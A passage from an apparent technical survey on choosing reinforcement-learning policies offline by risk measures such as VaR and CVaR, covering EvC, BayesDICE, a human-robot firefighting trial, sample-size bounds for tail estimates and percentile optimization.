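In *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming*, Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues (2024) applied a modified EvC outside simulation. In their game, a person and a robot have ten minutes to put out as many forest fires as they can. Every ten seconds, a controller decides whether the person steers the robot or it drives itself, and whether alarms are on. The logged data came from 18 people who each played four missions while the controller chose at random.

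Whether the team is performing well at a given moment can't be observed directly, so classifiers guess it from heart rate, eye movements and key presses, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.67. The researchers used the counts of the classifiers' right and wrong guesses as the parameters of Dirichlet distributions, which gave them a posterior over how reliable the guesses are. They drew 10,000 models from this posterior and ran six candidate policies through 10,000 simulated episodes in each model. The policies differed only in the discount factor used for planning. To save computing time, the researchers left out EvC's stopping rule.

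They chose the candidate with the highest VaR at level 0.5, which is the median return. They pooled the returns from all models and episodes, so the median describes a single mission and reflects both chance and model uncertainty. Although the paper's title includes "risk-sensitive", this criterion does not account for how bad the worse half of missions are.

Twenty-six new people then played under four controllers. The first was the random controller, and the second was the policy EvC chose. The third was the policy EvC chose when applied to a simpler model that treats the classifiers' guesses as correct, and it left the person in manual control throughout. The fourth kept the robot on automatic. Each score is the number of fires extinguished.

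| Controller | Mean | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.9 | 4 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| EvC, guesses taken at face value | 22.7 | 6 | 18.0 | 22.5 |
| EvC, performance treated as hidden | 23.4 | 14 | 18.5 | 24.0 |
| Always automatic | 25.6 | 9 | 25.3 | 27.0 |

Both policies that EvC chose scored significantly higher than the random controller (p < 0.05). The policy that treats performance as hidden had the better minimum score, which is encouraging, but that minimum comes from one mission, and the two EvC policies did not differ significantly. Nobody played under a candidate that EvC had rejected, so the trial supports learning a controller from the log but does not show how much the selection step contributed.

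The trial also revealed uncertainty that the posterior did not capture. The same random controller had averaged 22.1 with the original 18 players but averaged 17.9 with the new group, a statistically significant difference. Drawing more models from the posterior would not have predicted this difference, because all of them described the original players.

### A posterior over values without a transition model

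JFPDA's paper doubts that EvC can handle large numbers of states and actions, because it evaluates every candidate in a great many models. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2022) presents BayesDICE, which yields a posterior over a policy's value without a model of the transitions. It works with ratios. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of discounted time that a target policy π spends taking action a in state s, and d^D(s,a) the share of the log that consists of that pair. With ζ = d^π/d^D, the value of the policy is

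$$V(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r)\sim D}\big[\zeta(s,a)\,r\big]$$

In the one-step example, the factor in front drops out, and fast accounts for 4 of the 204 records. A policy that always chooses fast therefore has a ratio of 204/4 = 51 on those records and 0 on the slow ones. The weighted average reward is 4 × 51 × 1/204 = 1, the same as in the best-fitting model. A ratio this large means that few of the records contribute to the estimate.

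With many steps, nobody knows the ratios in advance, because they depend on where the policy leads. They do have to satisfy a balance condition. The time that the policy spends in each state must match the time it starts there plus the time it arrives from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d^\pi(s',a')$$

Here μ is the distribution of starting states and P is the transition probability. A finite log contains only samples of the transitions, so the data can confirm the balance only approximately, and many sets of ratios remain plausible. BayesDICE turns these noisy conditions into a posterior over the ratios, and each draw of the ratios gives a draw of the policy's value. The method still depends on coverage, because the ratio would require division by zero if the log never contained an action that the policy takes.

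The operator can choose the selection criterion after computing the posterior. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* argues that a single estimate or a confidence bound for each policy does not suit every purpose. Its example is a recommendation service that can deploy a few policies from a long list and wants the best one to be among them. The choice between fast and slow also depends on the purpose. The posterior probability that fast is worth more than slow is about 86%, so an operator who wants the policy most likely to be worth more should choose fast, while one who maximises VaR at 0.05 should choose slow.

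When the operator picks several policies, how their values vary together matters. Suppose a third action, a twin of fast, is always worth 0.01 more than fast. Fast and its twin have the two highest means, but picking them misses the best action about 13% of the time, because if one is worse than slow, the other probably is too. Picking the twin and slow always includes the best action. The operator can't work this out from a separate posterior for each policy, and has to evaluate all the candidates in the same sampled models or otherwise draw their values jointly.

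### SOReL, TOReL and the posterior median

Fellows and colleagues keep the transition model but replace exact calculation with their ensemble of neural networks. Their method, SOReL, predicts a policy's returns across the ensemble and uses the median prediction to estimate the policy's value. The spread of the predictions shows how uncertain that value remains given the log. The developer can use the median and spread to compare settings and finish tuning before deployment. A companion method, TOReL, extends the tuning procedure to other offline algorithms, including those that don't learn a model.

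Their theory measures how much about the dynamics remains unknown given the logged data. The measure, called the posterior information loss, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true dynamics and the dynamics of models drawn from the posterior. It is zero only when the posterior is concentrated on the true dynamics. The theory uses this loss to relate the quality of the learned model to regret, which is how much worse the deployed policy performs than the best one.

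Accurate estimates make a selection better informed but not cautious. The posterior distribution of fast's value has a long lower tail, so its median (0.871) is higher than its mean (0.833). Selecting by the median would therefore favor fast more strongly than selecting by the mean. It would also prefer policy A, worth 10 in 18 models and −20 in the other two, to policy B, worth 6 in all 20. An operator who wants protection against the bad models could select by a lower quantile of the same ensemble's values, within the limits set by the number of models in the ensemble.

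### Why choosing can be as hard as measuring

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing a policy from a list is no easier than estimating a policy's value, even though an operator can know that one policy is better than another without knowing the value of either. They measure difficulty by the number of logged episodes needed to choose, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best candidate's.

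One way to choose a policy is to estimate every candidate's value to within ε/2 and take the one with the highest estimate. The chosen policy's true value is then at most ε below that of the best candidate. To keep the total failure probability at or below δ, each estimate can be allowed a failure probability of δ divided by the number of candidates. The resulting error term grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so going from 10 candidates to 100 raises it by about 41%.

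Conversely, Liu and colleagues show how to turn any reliable selector into an evaluator. To estimate a policy π's value J, which lies between 0 and V_max, they add a new first step to the environment with two actions. One action gives a known reward r and ends the episode, and the other gives no reward and leads into the original environment. The selector then chooses between two candidates, one that takes the known reward and one that enters the original environment and follows π. Its choice shows whether J is above or below r. Because the new step is fully known, the evaluator can add it to the logged episodes without running any new trials.

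Setting r to the midpoint of the range that could contain J halves that range with each comparison. If V_max is 1 and J is 0.6, the selector picks π at r = 0.5 and the sure reward at r = 0.75 and r = 0.625, so J lies between 0.5 and 0.625. Seven comparisons determine J to within 1/128. A reliable selector can choose wrongly only if r and J differ by less than its tolerance, so the error in the estimate stays small. The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of V_max/ε. If selection needed far fewer episodes than evaluation in every environment, this procedure could evaluate a policy with similarly few episodes, which contradicts known lower bounds.

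Under those bounds, the number of episodes needed can grow as A^(H−1)/ε², where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. In the worst environments, a reward follows only one particular sequence of actions, and under any behaviour policy some sequence is too rare for the log to contain. With the 25 sepsis actions and ten steps, A^(H−1) is 25⁹, or about 4 trillion. Bayesian methods such as EvC have the same limitation. Where the log has no data, their estimates come from the prior, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior.

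The theorem concerns the worst case, and some choices are easy. If all the candidates have the same value, any choice is correct, however hard that value is to estimate. But selection can also go badly on ordinary data. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how a target policy would perform, using data logged by another policy. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), a common form of OPE, learns the target policy's value function through repeated regression on logged transitions. Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies on logs from two Atari games, varying the number of training steps and the degree of conservatism, and scored them with FQE on five datasets. The rank correlation between estimated and true performance was 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. Ignoring ties, this means FQE put about 56% of pairs in the right order for Seaquest and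 about 51% for Breakout, compared with 50% by chance.

OPE methods can themselves need tuning, which creates another selection problem. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* proposes selectors with theoretical guarantees that choose among candidate value functions or transition models based on how well each candidate evaluates a given policy.

### Selecting by Bellman error

Many algorithms produce a value function q along with the policy. It assigns to each state and action an estimate of the total reward from then on, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. If q is exactly optimal, each estimate equals the expected reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. The Bellman error measures the departure from this rule. For an episode of H steps without discounting, Liu and colleagues define it as

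$$\mathcal{E}(q)=\frac1H\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_h}\Big[\big(q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}[R+\max_{a'}q(S',a')\mid s,a]\big)^2\Big]$$

where μ_h is the distribution of states and actions in the log at step h, and the term for the next state is zero at the last step. The operator selects the policy whose q has the smallest error.

A small error implies a good policy only under two assumptions. The log must cover the states and actions that the candidates and the optimal policy would visit, so that none of these policies visits a pair more than C times as often as the log does. And at least one candidate must have a small Bellman error, at most ε_sub. If the selector finds the smallest error to within ε_est, the loss of value is then at most

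$$2H\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sub}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{est}})}$$

More data reduces ε_est but not ε_sub. With H = 10, C = 4 and ε_sub = 0.0001, the bound is still 0.4 with unlimited data, which is weak if returns lie between 0 and 1. Selection by FQE only needs the data to cover the candidate policies, and it can find the best one even when all of them are mediocre. The Bellman error instead measures how close q is to the optimal value function, but a policy can be good even if its q is wrong. For example, adding 5 to every entry of an optimal q does not change the order of the actions, so the policy stays optimal. But with ten steps, the Bellman error rises from 0 to 2.5, all of it from the last step.

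Randomness can also make the squared difference between an estimate and the observed outcome positive even when the estimate is correct. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the episode then ends. The correct estimate is 0.5 and its Bellman error is zero, but the squared difference between the estimate and the observed reward is always 0.25. Liu and colleagues review earlier experiments in which selection by these raw one-step differences worked poorly.

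Their own method, Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), estimates the Bellman error and has a simple way to choose its own settings by cross-validation, which checks predictions on held-out parts of the log. FQE has no such direct check, because the log doesn't record the target policy's long-run value. When the assumptions hold, selection by Bellman error can need fewer samples than OPE, as IBES did in several of their test environments. It suits an operator with broad data and a candidate whose value function is likely to be nearly right. A log from cautious doctors, in which some treatments are almost absent, meets neither condition.

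### The limit set by the list

The loss from selection has two parts:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)\big]+\big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

Here Π is the list and π̂ is the chosen policy. A better selector reduces only the second bracket, so if every candidate is poor, even a perfect selector can only return the least poor one. According to JFPDA's paper, EvC's choice may be safer than the best-fitting model's policy without being good, and it can still be catastrophic if the log is small or narrow. An operator can guard against this by putting current practice on the list, or by refusing to deploy any candidate whose VaR falls below a fixed minimum.

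In the firefighting trial, the always-automatic controller had a higher mean, median and lower quartile than either policy EvC chose, but EvC could not have selected it because it was not among the six candidates for the hidden-performance model. Its action was available to the learned policies at every step. Angelotti and colleagues had reason to exclude it from the comparison, since a human operator has to stay alert and responsible in critical missions, but the number of fires extinguished does not measure whether the operator does.

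Lengthening the list helps only where the policies can be enumerated. The chain has 32 deterministic policies, and EvC's code includes an option to search them all, but the lake has far too many. Even a complete list of deterministic policies can omit the policy with the best CVaR. If two policies like A do badly in different models, each has a CVaR of −20 at α = 0.10, but picking one of them at random at the start of each episode raises the CVaR to −5.

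## How many samples does an estimate of the tail need?

Except in a one-step example like fast and slow, nobody can write down a policy's posterior value distribution exactly. The operator has to estimate its tail from a finite sample, and only a small share of that sample falls in the tail.

Models drawn from the posterior are much easier to get than episodes from the real environment. A draw takes only computing time, so ten thousand draws are often practical. A real episode requires a patient or a machine, and an offline project cannot collect new ones. Its log holds a fixed number of episodes, mostly from another policy, and reweighting them to fit the target policy reduces the effective sample size further. Estimates from episodes also improve slowly. *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* (2023) proves that for the mean, VaR and CVaR alike, the number of samples must grow at least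 with the inverse square of the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data.

Drawing more models reduces simulation error but adds no information about the true environment. A million draws would estimate fast's VaR as 0.549, accurate to about three decimal places, but the estimate would still be based on four tries. Four more successful tries would change the posterior to Beta(1,9) and raise the VaR to 0.717, above slow's.

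The counts below assume independent draws, such as those sampled directly from Dirichlet posteriors. Lobo and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates each model by modifying the previous one. Successive models therefore resemble each other, and more are needed for the same accuracy.

### A VaR guarantee from the lowest draw

Suppose an operator draws n models and computes the policy's value in each. Each value exceeds the VaR at level 0.05 with probability at most 0.95, so the chance that all n exceed it is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound is 0.051 for n = 58 and 0.049 for n = 59, so with 59 draws the operator can be 95% confident that the lowest value is no higher than the VaR. For the VaR at level 0.01, the condition is 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 299 draws.

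This argument works for any distribution, but the bound is loose. For fast, the lowest of 59 values is typically about 0.41, well below the VaR of 0.549. A larger sample allows a tighter bound, because the operator can use a value further up the sorted list. With 1,000 draws, the 39th lowest value is at or below the VaR with 95% confidence, and for fast it is typically about 0.52. The stopping rule in EvC, which is based on finding two sorted values that bracket the quantile, uses similar reasoning.

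A general inequality can require far more draws than this direct count. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gives an interval for the VaR that also needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. Its ends are the sample quantiles a distance w above and below the chosen level, and it contains the VaR with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−nw²/2). At α = 0.05, w can be at most 0.05 because the lower quantile's level can't be negative, so 95% confidence takes about 2,950 draws. It needs this many because its proof controls the error at many levels at once, while the direct count uses the exact probability at one level.

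### Why a thin density is costly

A lower bound may be all that an operator needs to approve a policy, but comparing policies takes an estimate that is close to the VaR on both sides. Lobo and colleagues give the number of draws for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. When ε is small, it is about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\eta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

where η is the density of the policy's value at the VaR, meaning how tightly the plausible values crowd together there.

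The density matters because a sample determines a quantile's level more directly than its value. Pandey and colleagues show that the value changes with the level at a rate of 1/η. The density of fast at its VaR is about 0.46, so an error of one percentage point in the level moves the estimate by 0.022. The density of slow at its VaR is about 8.2, so the same error moves its estimate by only 0.001.

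For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 89,000 draws for fast and 270 for slow. The figure for slow is rough, since 0.01 is about one standard deviation of its value. Both figures are also high, because the formula allows for the variance of an event with a probability of one half, and the event here has a probability of 5%. The usual large-sample approximation, which uses the variance at 5%, gives about 8,800 draws for fast. On either calculation, the policy with the least data needs by far the most draws.

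If the density is zero, the estimate may never converge, however many draws are added. Suppose policy A is worth 10 in 90% of the models and −20 in the rest. At α = 0.10, its estimated VaR is 10 if at most a tenth of the draws come from the bad models and −20 otherwise. In a large sample, the two results are about equally likely. Reporting the VaR at several nearby levels would reveal the jump between them.

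### Four hundred times as many draws for CVaR

CVaR depends on how low the values in the tail go as well as on where the tail begins. A simple guarantee for it comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which concerns the distribution function F(x), the probability that a value is at most x. Let F̂(x) be the share of the n draws that are at most x. Then

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_x |\hat F(x)-F(x)|>w\Big)\le 2e^{-2nw^2}$$

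Suppose that all values lie between 0 and 1. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR contains the expected shortfall below a threshold z, which equals the area under F from 0 to z:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup_{0\le z\le1}\Big\{z-\frac1\alpha\int_0^zF(x)\,dx\Big\}$$

If F̂ is within w of F everywhere, replacing one by the other changes the area by at most w. The expression in braces then changes by at most w/α for every z, and so does its maximum. For an error of at most ε, the operator needs w = αε. Setting the right side of the DKW inequality equal to δ gives

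$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 73,800 draws. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard counterpart for a mean, has the same formula without α² and gives 185, which is smaller by a factor of 1/α², or 400. Rivera Cardoso and Xu (2018), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit*, obtain the same dependence on α, up to a logarithmic factor, by a different method.

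These figures are for an error of a tenth of the possible range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100, so that error is 10. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 10,000 times as many draws.

### Sharper bounds

The factor 1/α² overstates the number of draws needed. About αn of the n draws fall in the tail, and the shortfall below the VaR is zero for the rest. The shortfall's variance is therefore at most α, as *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) points out, so the average of n shortfalls has a standard error of at most √(α/n). The CVaR formula divides this average by α, which makes the standard error at most 1/√(αn). The number of draws therefore needs to grow only in proportion to 1/α.

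Wang and colleagues also show that no method can avoid this factor entirely. Their proof compares two all-or-nothing rewards with slightly different success rates. For example, one policy might fail in 5% of cases and another in 4%, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. At α = 0.05, the first has a CVaR of 0. The worst 5% of cases for the second are four-fifths failures and one-fifth successes, so its CVaR is 0.2. An estimator accurate to within 0.1 must be able to distinguish the two policies. Any method needs about 4,600 draws to do that with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The requirement of 73,800 is therefore at most about 16 times too high. It also follows that 185 draws could never be enough for a general guarantee.

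The most widely cited improvement is Brown's, from 2007. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, restate it for costs. For rewards between 0 and 1, the estimated CVaR exceeds the true one by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}$$

with probability at most δ. This covers the dangerous direction, in which the policy looks safer than it is. Brown's bound for the other direction still contains 1/α², and Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, credit Wang and Gao (2010) with correcting that. The table gives the draws needed for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence.

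| Guarantee | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, either direction (Hoeffding) | 185 | 185 |
| CVaR, either direction (DKW) | 73,800 | 1,844,000 |
| CVaR, overestimates only (DKW) | 59,900 | 1,498,000 |
| CVaR, overestimates only (Brown) | 40,900 | 204,700 |

Brown's bound requires a continuous distribution. This rules out all-or-nothing rewards, and also a posterior that the analyst has replaced with a few models. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, drop that requirement and use the draws themselves to tighten the bound. Pariente and Indelman found a simpler way to write the result. For rewards, with a as the lowest possible value and w = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), it becomes

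$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac w\alpha\Big)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-w}(X)+\frac w\alpha\,a$$

The formula assumes that the sample has missed a fraction w of the probability, all of it at the worst possible value. The lowest values in the sample make up the rest of the tail.

The fast policy has a true CVaR of 0.458. With 5,000 draws and a sample that matches the posterior, the plain DKW argument guarantees only 0.11, Brown's bound guarantees 0.17, and Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound guarantees 0.27. The slow policy has a true CVaR of 0.654, and its plausible values are all close to 0.68. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound still guarantees only about 0.43 for it, because the bound cannot rule out an unseen group of models in which the slow policy is worth nothing.

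If w is at least α, the bound reduces to the worst possible value and is uninformative. At 95% confidence, this happens with fewer than 600 draws when α is 0.05, or fewer than about 15,000 when α is 0.01. Brown's bound deteriorates more slowly as α shrinks, so it can be better for very small tails.

The guarantee requires knowing the worst possible value. One passage in the original paper mistakenly said that the upper bound on the CVaR of a loss does not depend on the largest possible loss. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this to the smallest possible loss.

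Guarantees that hold for every distribution require many more samples than a typical posterior needs. The standard error of an estimated CVaR is roughly the standard deviation of the shortfall below the VaR, divided by α√n. For fast, this is 0.53/√n, so about 2,700 draws give an error of at most 0.02 with 95% probability. A few thousand models are usually enough for a smooth posterior like this one. However, an operator who estimates the standard error from the draws assumes that they include every kind of bad model that matters.

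All these counts are for estimating the tail of one fixed policy. Learning a policy with a nearly optimal CVaR from samples of the environment can require more samples. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of samples that grows with SA/(ε²(1 − γ)²α²), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. A sharper proof therefore cannot remove the factor 1/α² in this setting.

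### Light and heavy tails

Bounded values limit how much an unsampled model can lower the CVaR. Without a limit, no finite sample can guarantee anything about CVaR. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) shows this by moving a tiny amount of probability very far into the tail, which changes CVaR a lot but barely affects the data one is likely to see. Suppose a policy loses a million in one model out of 100,000. That model alone lowers the CVaR at 0.05 by 200, but a sample of 10,000 models would miss it nine times out of ten. The VaR would barely change, so VaR bounds need no assumption about how fast the tail thins out.

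For CVaR, Kolla and colleagues therefore restrict the distribution to sub-Gaussian variables, whose tails thin out at least as fast as a normal distribution's, and sub-exponential ones, whose tails may be as heavy as an exponential distribution's. Their bounds cover only one direction of error, but *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) covers both. For light tails and small errors, the number of draws needed again grows with 1/(α²ε²).

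For heavier tails, Prashanth and colleagues assume only that the average of |X|ᵖ is finite for some p above 1 and at most 2. The number of draws then grows as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha\varepsilon}\right)^{p/(p-1)}$$

Halving the error takes 4 times as many draws at p = 2, 8 times as many at p = 1.5, and 64 times as many at p = 1.2. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a bound for averages of heavy-tailed variables in which the error shrinks at these rates as the sample size grows.

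To achieve this rate, Prashanth and colleagues discard any draw beyond a cut-off that rises as the sample grows. This prevents one extreme draw from dominating the estimate, but it also removes the disasters that a cautious operator most wants to know about. Setting the cut-off also requires a known limit on the average of |X|ᵖ. The bounds contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so they show how the sample size should grow but don't give a number to use.

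These difficulties don't arise in most problems in this field because the rewards have known limits. In the sepsis model, for instance, the return always lies between 0 and 1. Heavy tails are a more realistic concern when losses have no natural upper limit, as with investments or repair costs.

### Draws from a cheaper model

When each simulation is slow, an operator may prefer to draw from a simplified model. Pariente and Indelman derive guarantees for such draws. They study planning when the agent cannot observe the state directly, but their main inequality holds for any two random quantities X and Y. Suppose the operator wants the CVaR of X, can draw only from Y, and knows that their distribution functions never differ by more than d. The bound from the previous formula still holds for draws of Y if w is replaced by w + d and a is the lowest value that either X or Y can take.

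More draws reduce w but leave d unchanged. Suppose Y has the same distribution as fast's value and d is 0.02. With α = 0.05, the bound becomes informative at about 1,700 draws. Even with unlimited draws, it guarantees a CVaR of only 0.25 for X, compared with 0.458 for Y.

The difference also accumulates over an episode. Pariente and Indelman bound d by adding up the expected differences between the two models' transition probabilities at every step. If these average 0.001 over 50 steps, the sum is 0.05, and the guarantee at the 5% level is uninformative. But when the simplified model is close enough, a planner can use the bounds to discard clearly inferior actions without running the full model. In their experiments, the bounds reliably separated safe from dangerous policies and saved substantial computing time.

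The same inequality applies when Y comes from an approximate posterior. If the approximate distribution of a policy's value is off by five percentage points anywhere, this method gives no guarantee about the worst 5%, no matter how many models the operator draws.

### Five networks and a 5% tail

An ensemble of neural networks approximates a posterior using very few draws. With n draws and a tail of probability α, the expected number of draws in the tail is αn. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) treats αn as the effective sample size for CVaR and shows that the ordinary statistical error is proportional to 1/√(αn). For a 5% tail, an ensemble of five networks contains on average only 0.25 members from the tail, and an ensemble of seven contains 0.35.

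Even if the members were independent draws from the exact posterior, the lowest of five values would be above the VaR at 0.05 about 77% of the time, and the lowest of seven about 70% of the time. By the counting argument from the 59 draws, the lowest of five values is below the 45% quantile with 95% confidence, and the lowest of seven is below the 35% quantile. Both bounds are too high to be of much use for assessing the worst cases.

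The lowest of five values for fast is typically 0.66, about the same as for slow. An operator who compared the two actions by their ensemble minima would choose fast about half the time, although slow is clearly better by VaR and CVaR at the 5% level.

Fitting a normal distribution to the five values would give an estimate for any tail level, but that estimate would depend mostly on the assumption of normality. The fit is also unstable. Even if the values are normal, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. Members trained on the same data with the same architecture may also share errors, in which case five networks provide less information than five independent draws. A modest ensemble can be used to estimate the median or the lower third of the distribution, but for a 5% tail the operator needs at least 59 members or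 a way to generate models with less compute.

### Simulated episodes inside each sampled model

The calculations so far assume that the operator knows the policy's value in each sampled model exactly. When the states can be listed in a table, the operator can find this value by solving the linear equations. In larger problems, the operator has to run m simulated episodes, or rollouts, in each model and average their returns. Chance in the rollouts adds to the spread of these averages, so their variance across models is the epistemic term plus 1/m of the aleatoric term, the same as for the average of m episodes in one unknown model.

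Drawing more models does not reduce the aleatoric part. With one rollout per model (m = 1), the operator would measure the tail of single returns, which vary with both the model and chance. For fast, that gives a CVaR of 0 instead of 0.458. With more rollouts per model, the estimate approaches the right figure, usually from below because noise spreads the values out and makes the tail look worse.

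The distortion is largest, relative to the true spread, for policies that the log covers well. With 100 rollouts per model, slow's estimated CVaR is about 0.637 instead of 0.654. The gap between its mean and its CVaR nearly doubles, and most of the apparent epistemic uncertainty is simulation noise. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth of the epistemic standard deviation takes about 600 rollouts per model for fast and about 20,000 for slow. When a fixed budget is split between models and rollouts, more models reduce the random error in the tail estimate and more rollouts reduce its bias. The operator can check whether m is large enough by doubling it and seeing whether the CVaR changes.

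### Choosing the highest of several estimates

The highest of several tail estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased (the winner's curse). Suppose 20 candidates all share fast's posterior value distribution, and the operator evaluates each on its own batch of 1,000 models. Each estimated CVaR has a standard error of about 0.017, so the highest of the 20 will on average be about 0.03 above the true value. Using the same sampled models for every candidate reduces this overestimate when the candidates' values rise and fall together.

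As with EvC, dividing δ by the number of candidates K keeps a guarantee valid for whichever one wins. For the VaR bound based on the lowest draw, the condition becomes

$$0.95^n\le\frac{0.05}{K}$$

With K = 20, this takes 117 draws per candidate instead of 59, and with K = 100 it takes 149. Mansouri finds similarly slow growth for CVaR, where the ordinary error in choosing among M candidates is proportional to √(log(2M)/(αn)).

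An operator can also divide the draws unevenly among the candidates. Prashanth and colleagues adapt successive rejects, which evaluates all remaining candidates equally often in each round and then drops the one with the worst estimated CVaR. This removes clearly bad candidates early, so most of the draws go to the close contenders. Pandey and colleagues tried this approach on five driving routes in a traffic simulation of Chennai, using a risk score that weights long delays more heavily. The route with the lowest risk score, 362, had an average delay of 287, while the route with the shortest average delay, 267, had a risk score of 379. With 1,000 simulated trips in total, the method picked the route with the lowest risk score 91% of the time.

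When drawing models takes little compute, the most direct remedy is to evaluate the selected policy again on a fresh batch of models. The selection did not use these new draws, so 59 of them are enough for a 95% bound on the policy's VaR, however many candidates were compared. Fresh models cannot correct an error in the posterior, because they come from the same log and prior.

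## Can a policy be computed to have the best guaranteed percentile?

EvC and similar procedures can only choose among policies that someone has already put on a list. A more ambitious approach is to search all policies for the one whose value has the highest VaR. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study this problem. Their percentile criterion chooses a policy π and a guarantee y together:

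$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(V(\pi,M)\ge y \mid \text{log}\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here V(π, M) is the policy's value in a model M drawn from the posterior. The tail level for this value is δ, and α is reserved for the level used within a single state. The highest possible y is the VaR, so the operator gets both a policy and a number to quote before deployment. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that if the number is too low, stakeholders can collect more data or choose another method.

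### Why the search is hard

One case is easy. Suppose the transition probabilities are known and the uncertain rewards have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ_R and covariance Θ. Let x(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is then the sum of the rewards weighted by x, so it is also normal, and its VaR is

$$x^\top\mu_R - z_{1-\delta}\,\big\lVert\Theta^{1/2}x\big\rVert$$

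where z_{1−δ} is the normal quantile, 1.645 at δ = 0.05. For δ below one half, maximising this expression is a second-order cone program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, notes that the norm is the only addition to the ordinary planning problem.

Finding the policy with the best guaranteed percentile is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. According to Mannor, the problem is NP-hard even when the transitions are known, if the rewards can have any distribution.

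A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. An episode passes through two states, and in each one the operator chooses action A or action B. The rewards in each state are the same as those of policies A and B earlier. B earns 6 in all 20 equally likely models, while A earns 10 in 18 of them and −20 in the other two. The pair of models in which A earns −20 is different in the two states.

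| Actions chosen | Total value | VaR at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| A in both states | 20 in 16 models, −10 in 4 | −10 |
| A in one state, B in the other | 16 in 18 models, −14 in 2 | 16 |
| B in both states | 12 in all 20 | 12 |

The best plan uses A exactly once, so the best action in the second state depends on the action taken in the first. Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP, works backwards from the end of the episode and chooses the best action in each state regardless of earlier choices. If it maximised the VaR at 0.10 in each state separately, it would choose A twice and report a VaR of 20, although that plan's VaR is actually −10.

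The criterion in effect lets the operator ignore a fraction δ of the models, but the operator has to choose which ones. There are 190 ways to choose two of 20 models (δ = 0.10), and about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 of 1,000 (δ = 0.05).

### The second-order approximation

When transitions are uncertain, the value v = (I − γT)⁻¹r is a nonlinear function of the policy's transition table T. Delage and Mannor handle this with an approximation. Let T̂ be the posterior mean of T, let Δ = T − T̂ be the unknown error, and let X̂ = (I − γT̂)⁻¹. Then

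$$v=\hat X r+\gamma\hat X\Delta\hat X r+\gamma^2\hat X\Delta\hat X\Delta\hat X r+\cdots$$

The term with a single Δ averages to zero over the posterior. The term with two does not, because the average of a product of errors depends on their variances and covariances, which the Dirichlet posterior supplies. Dropping all later terms gives an estimate of the policy's mean value,

$$F(\pi)=\mu^\top\big(\hat v+\gamma^2\hat X\hat Q\hat v\big),\qquad \hat v=\hat Xr,\quad \hat Q=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\hat X\Delta]$$

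where μ is the distribution of starting states. An operator can calculate F for any policy directly from the counts in the log. Finding the policy with the highest F is harder because F is not concave and can have several local peaks, but Mannor reports that modern solvers manage about 1,000 states.

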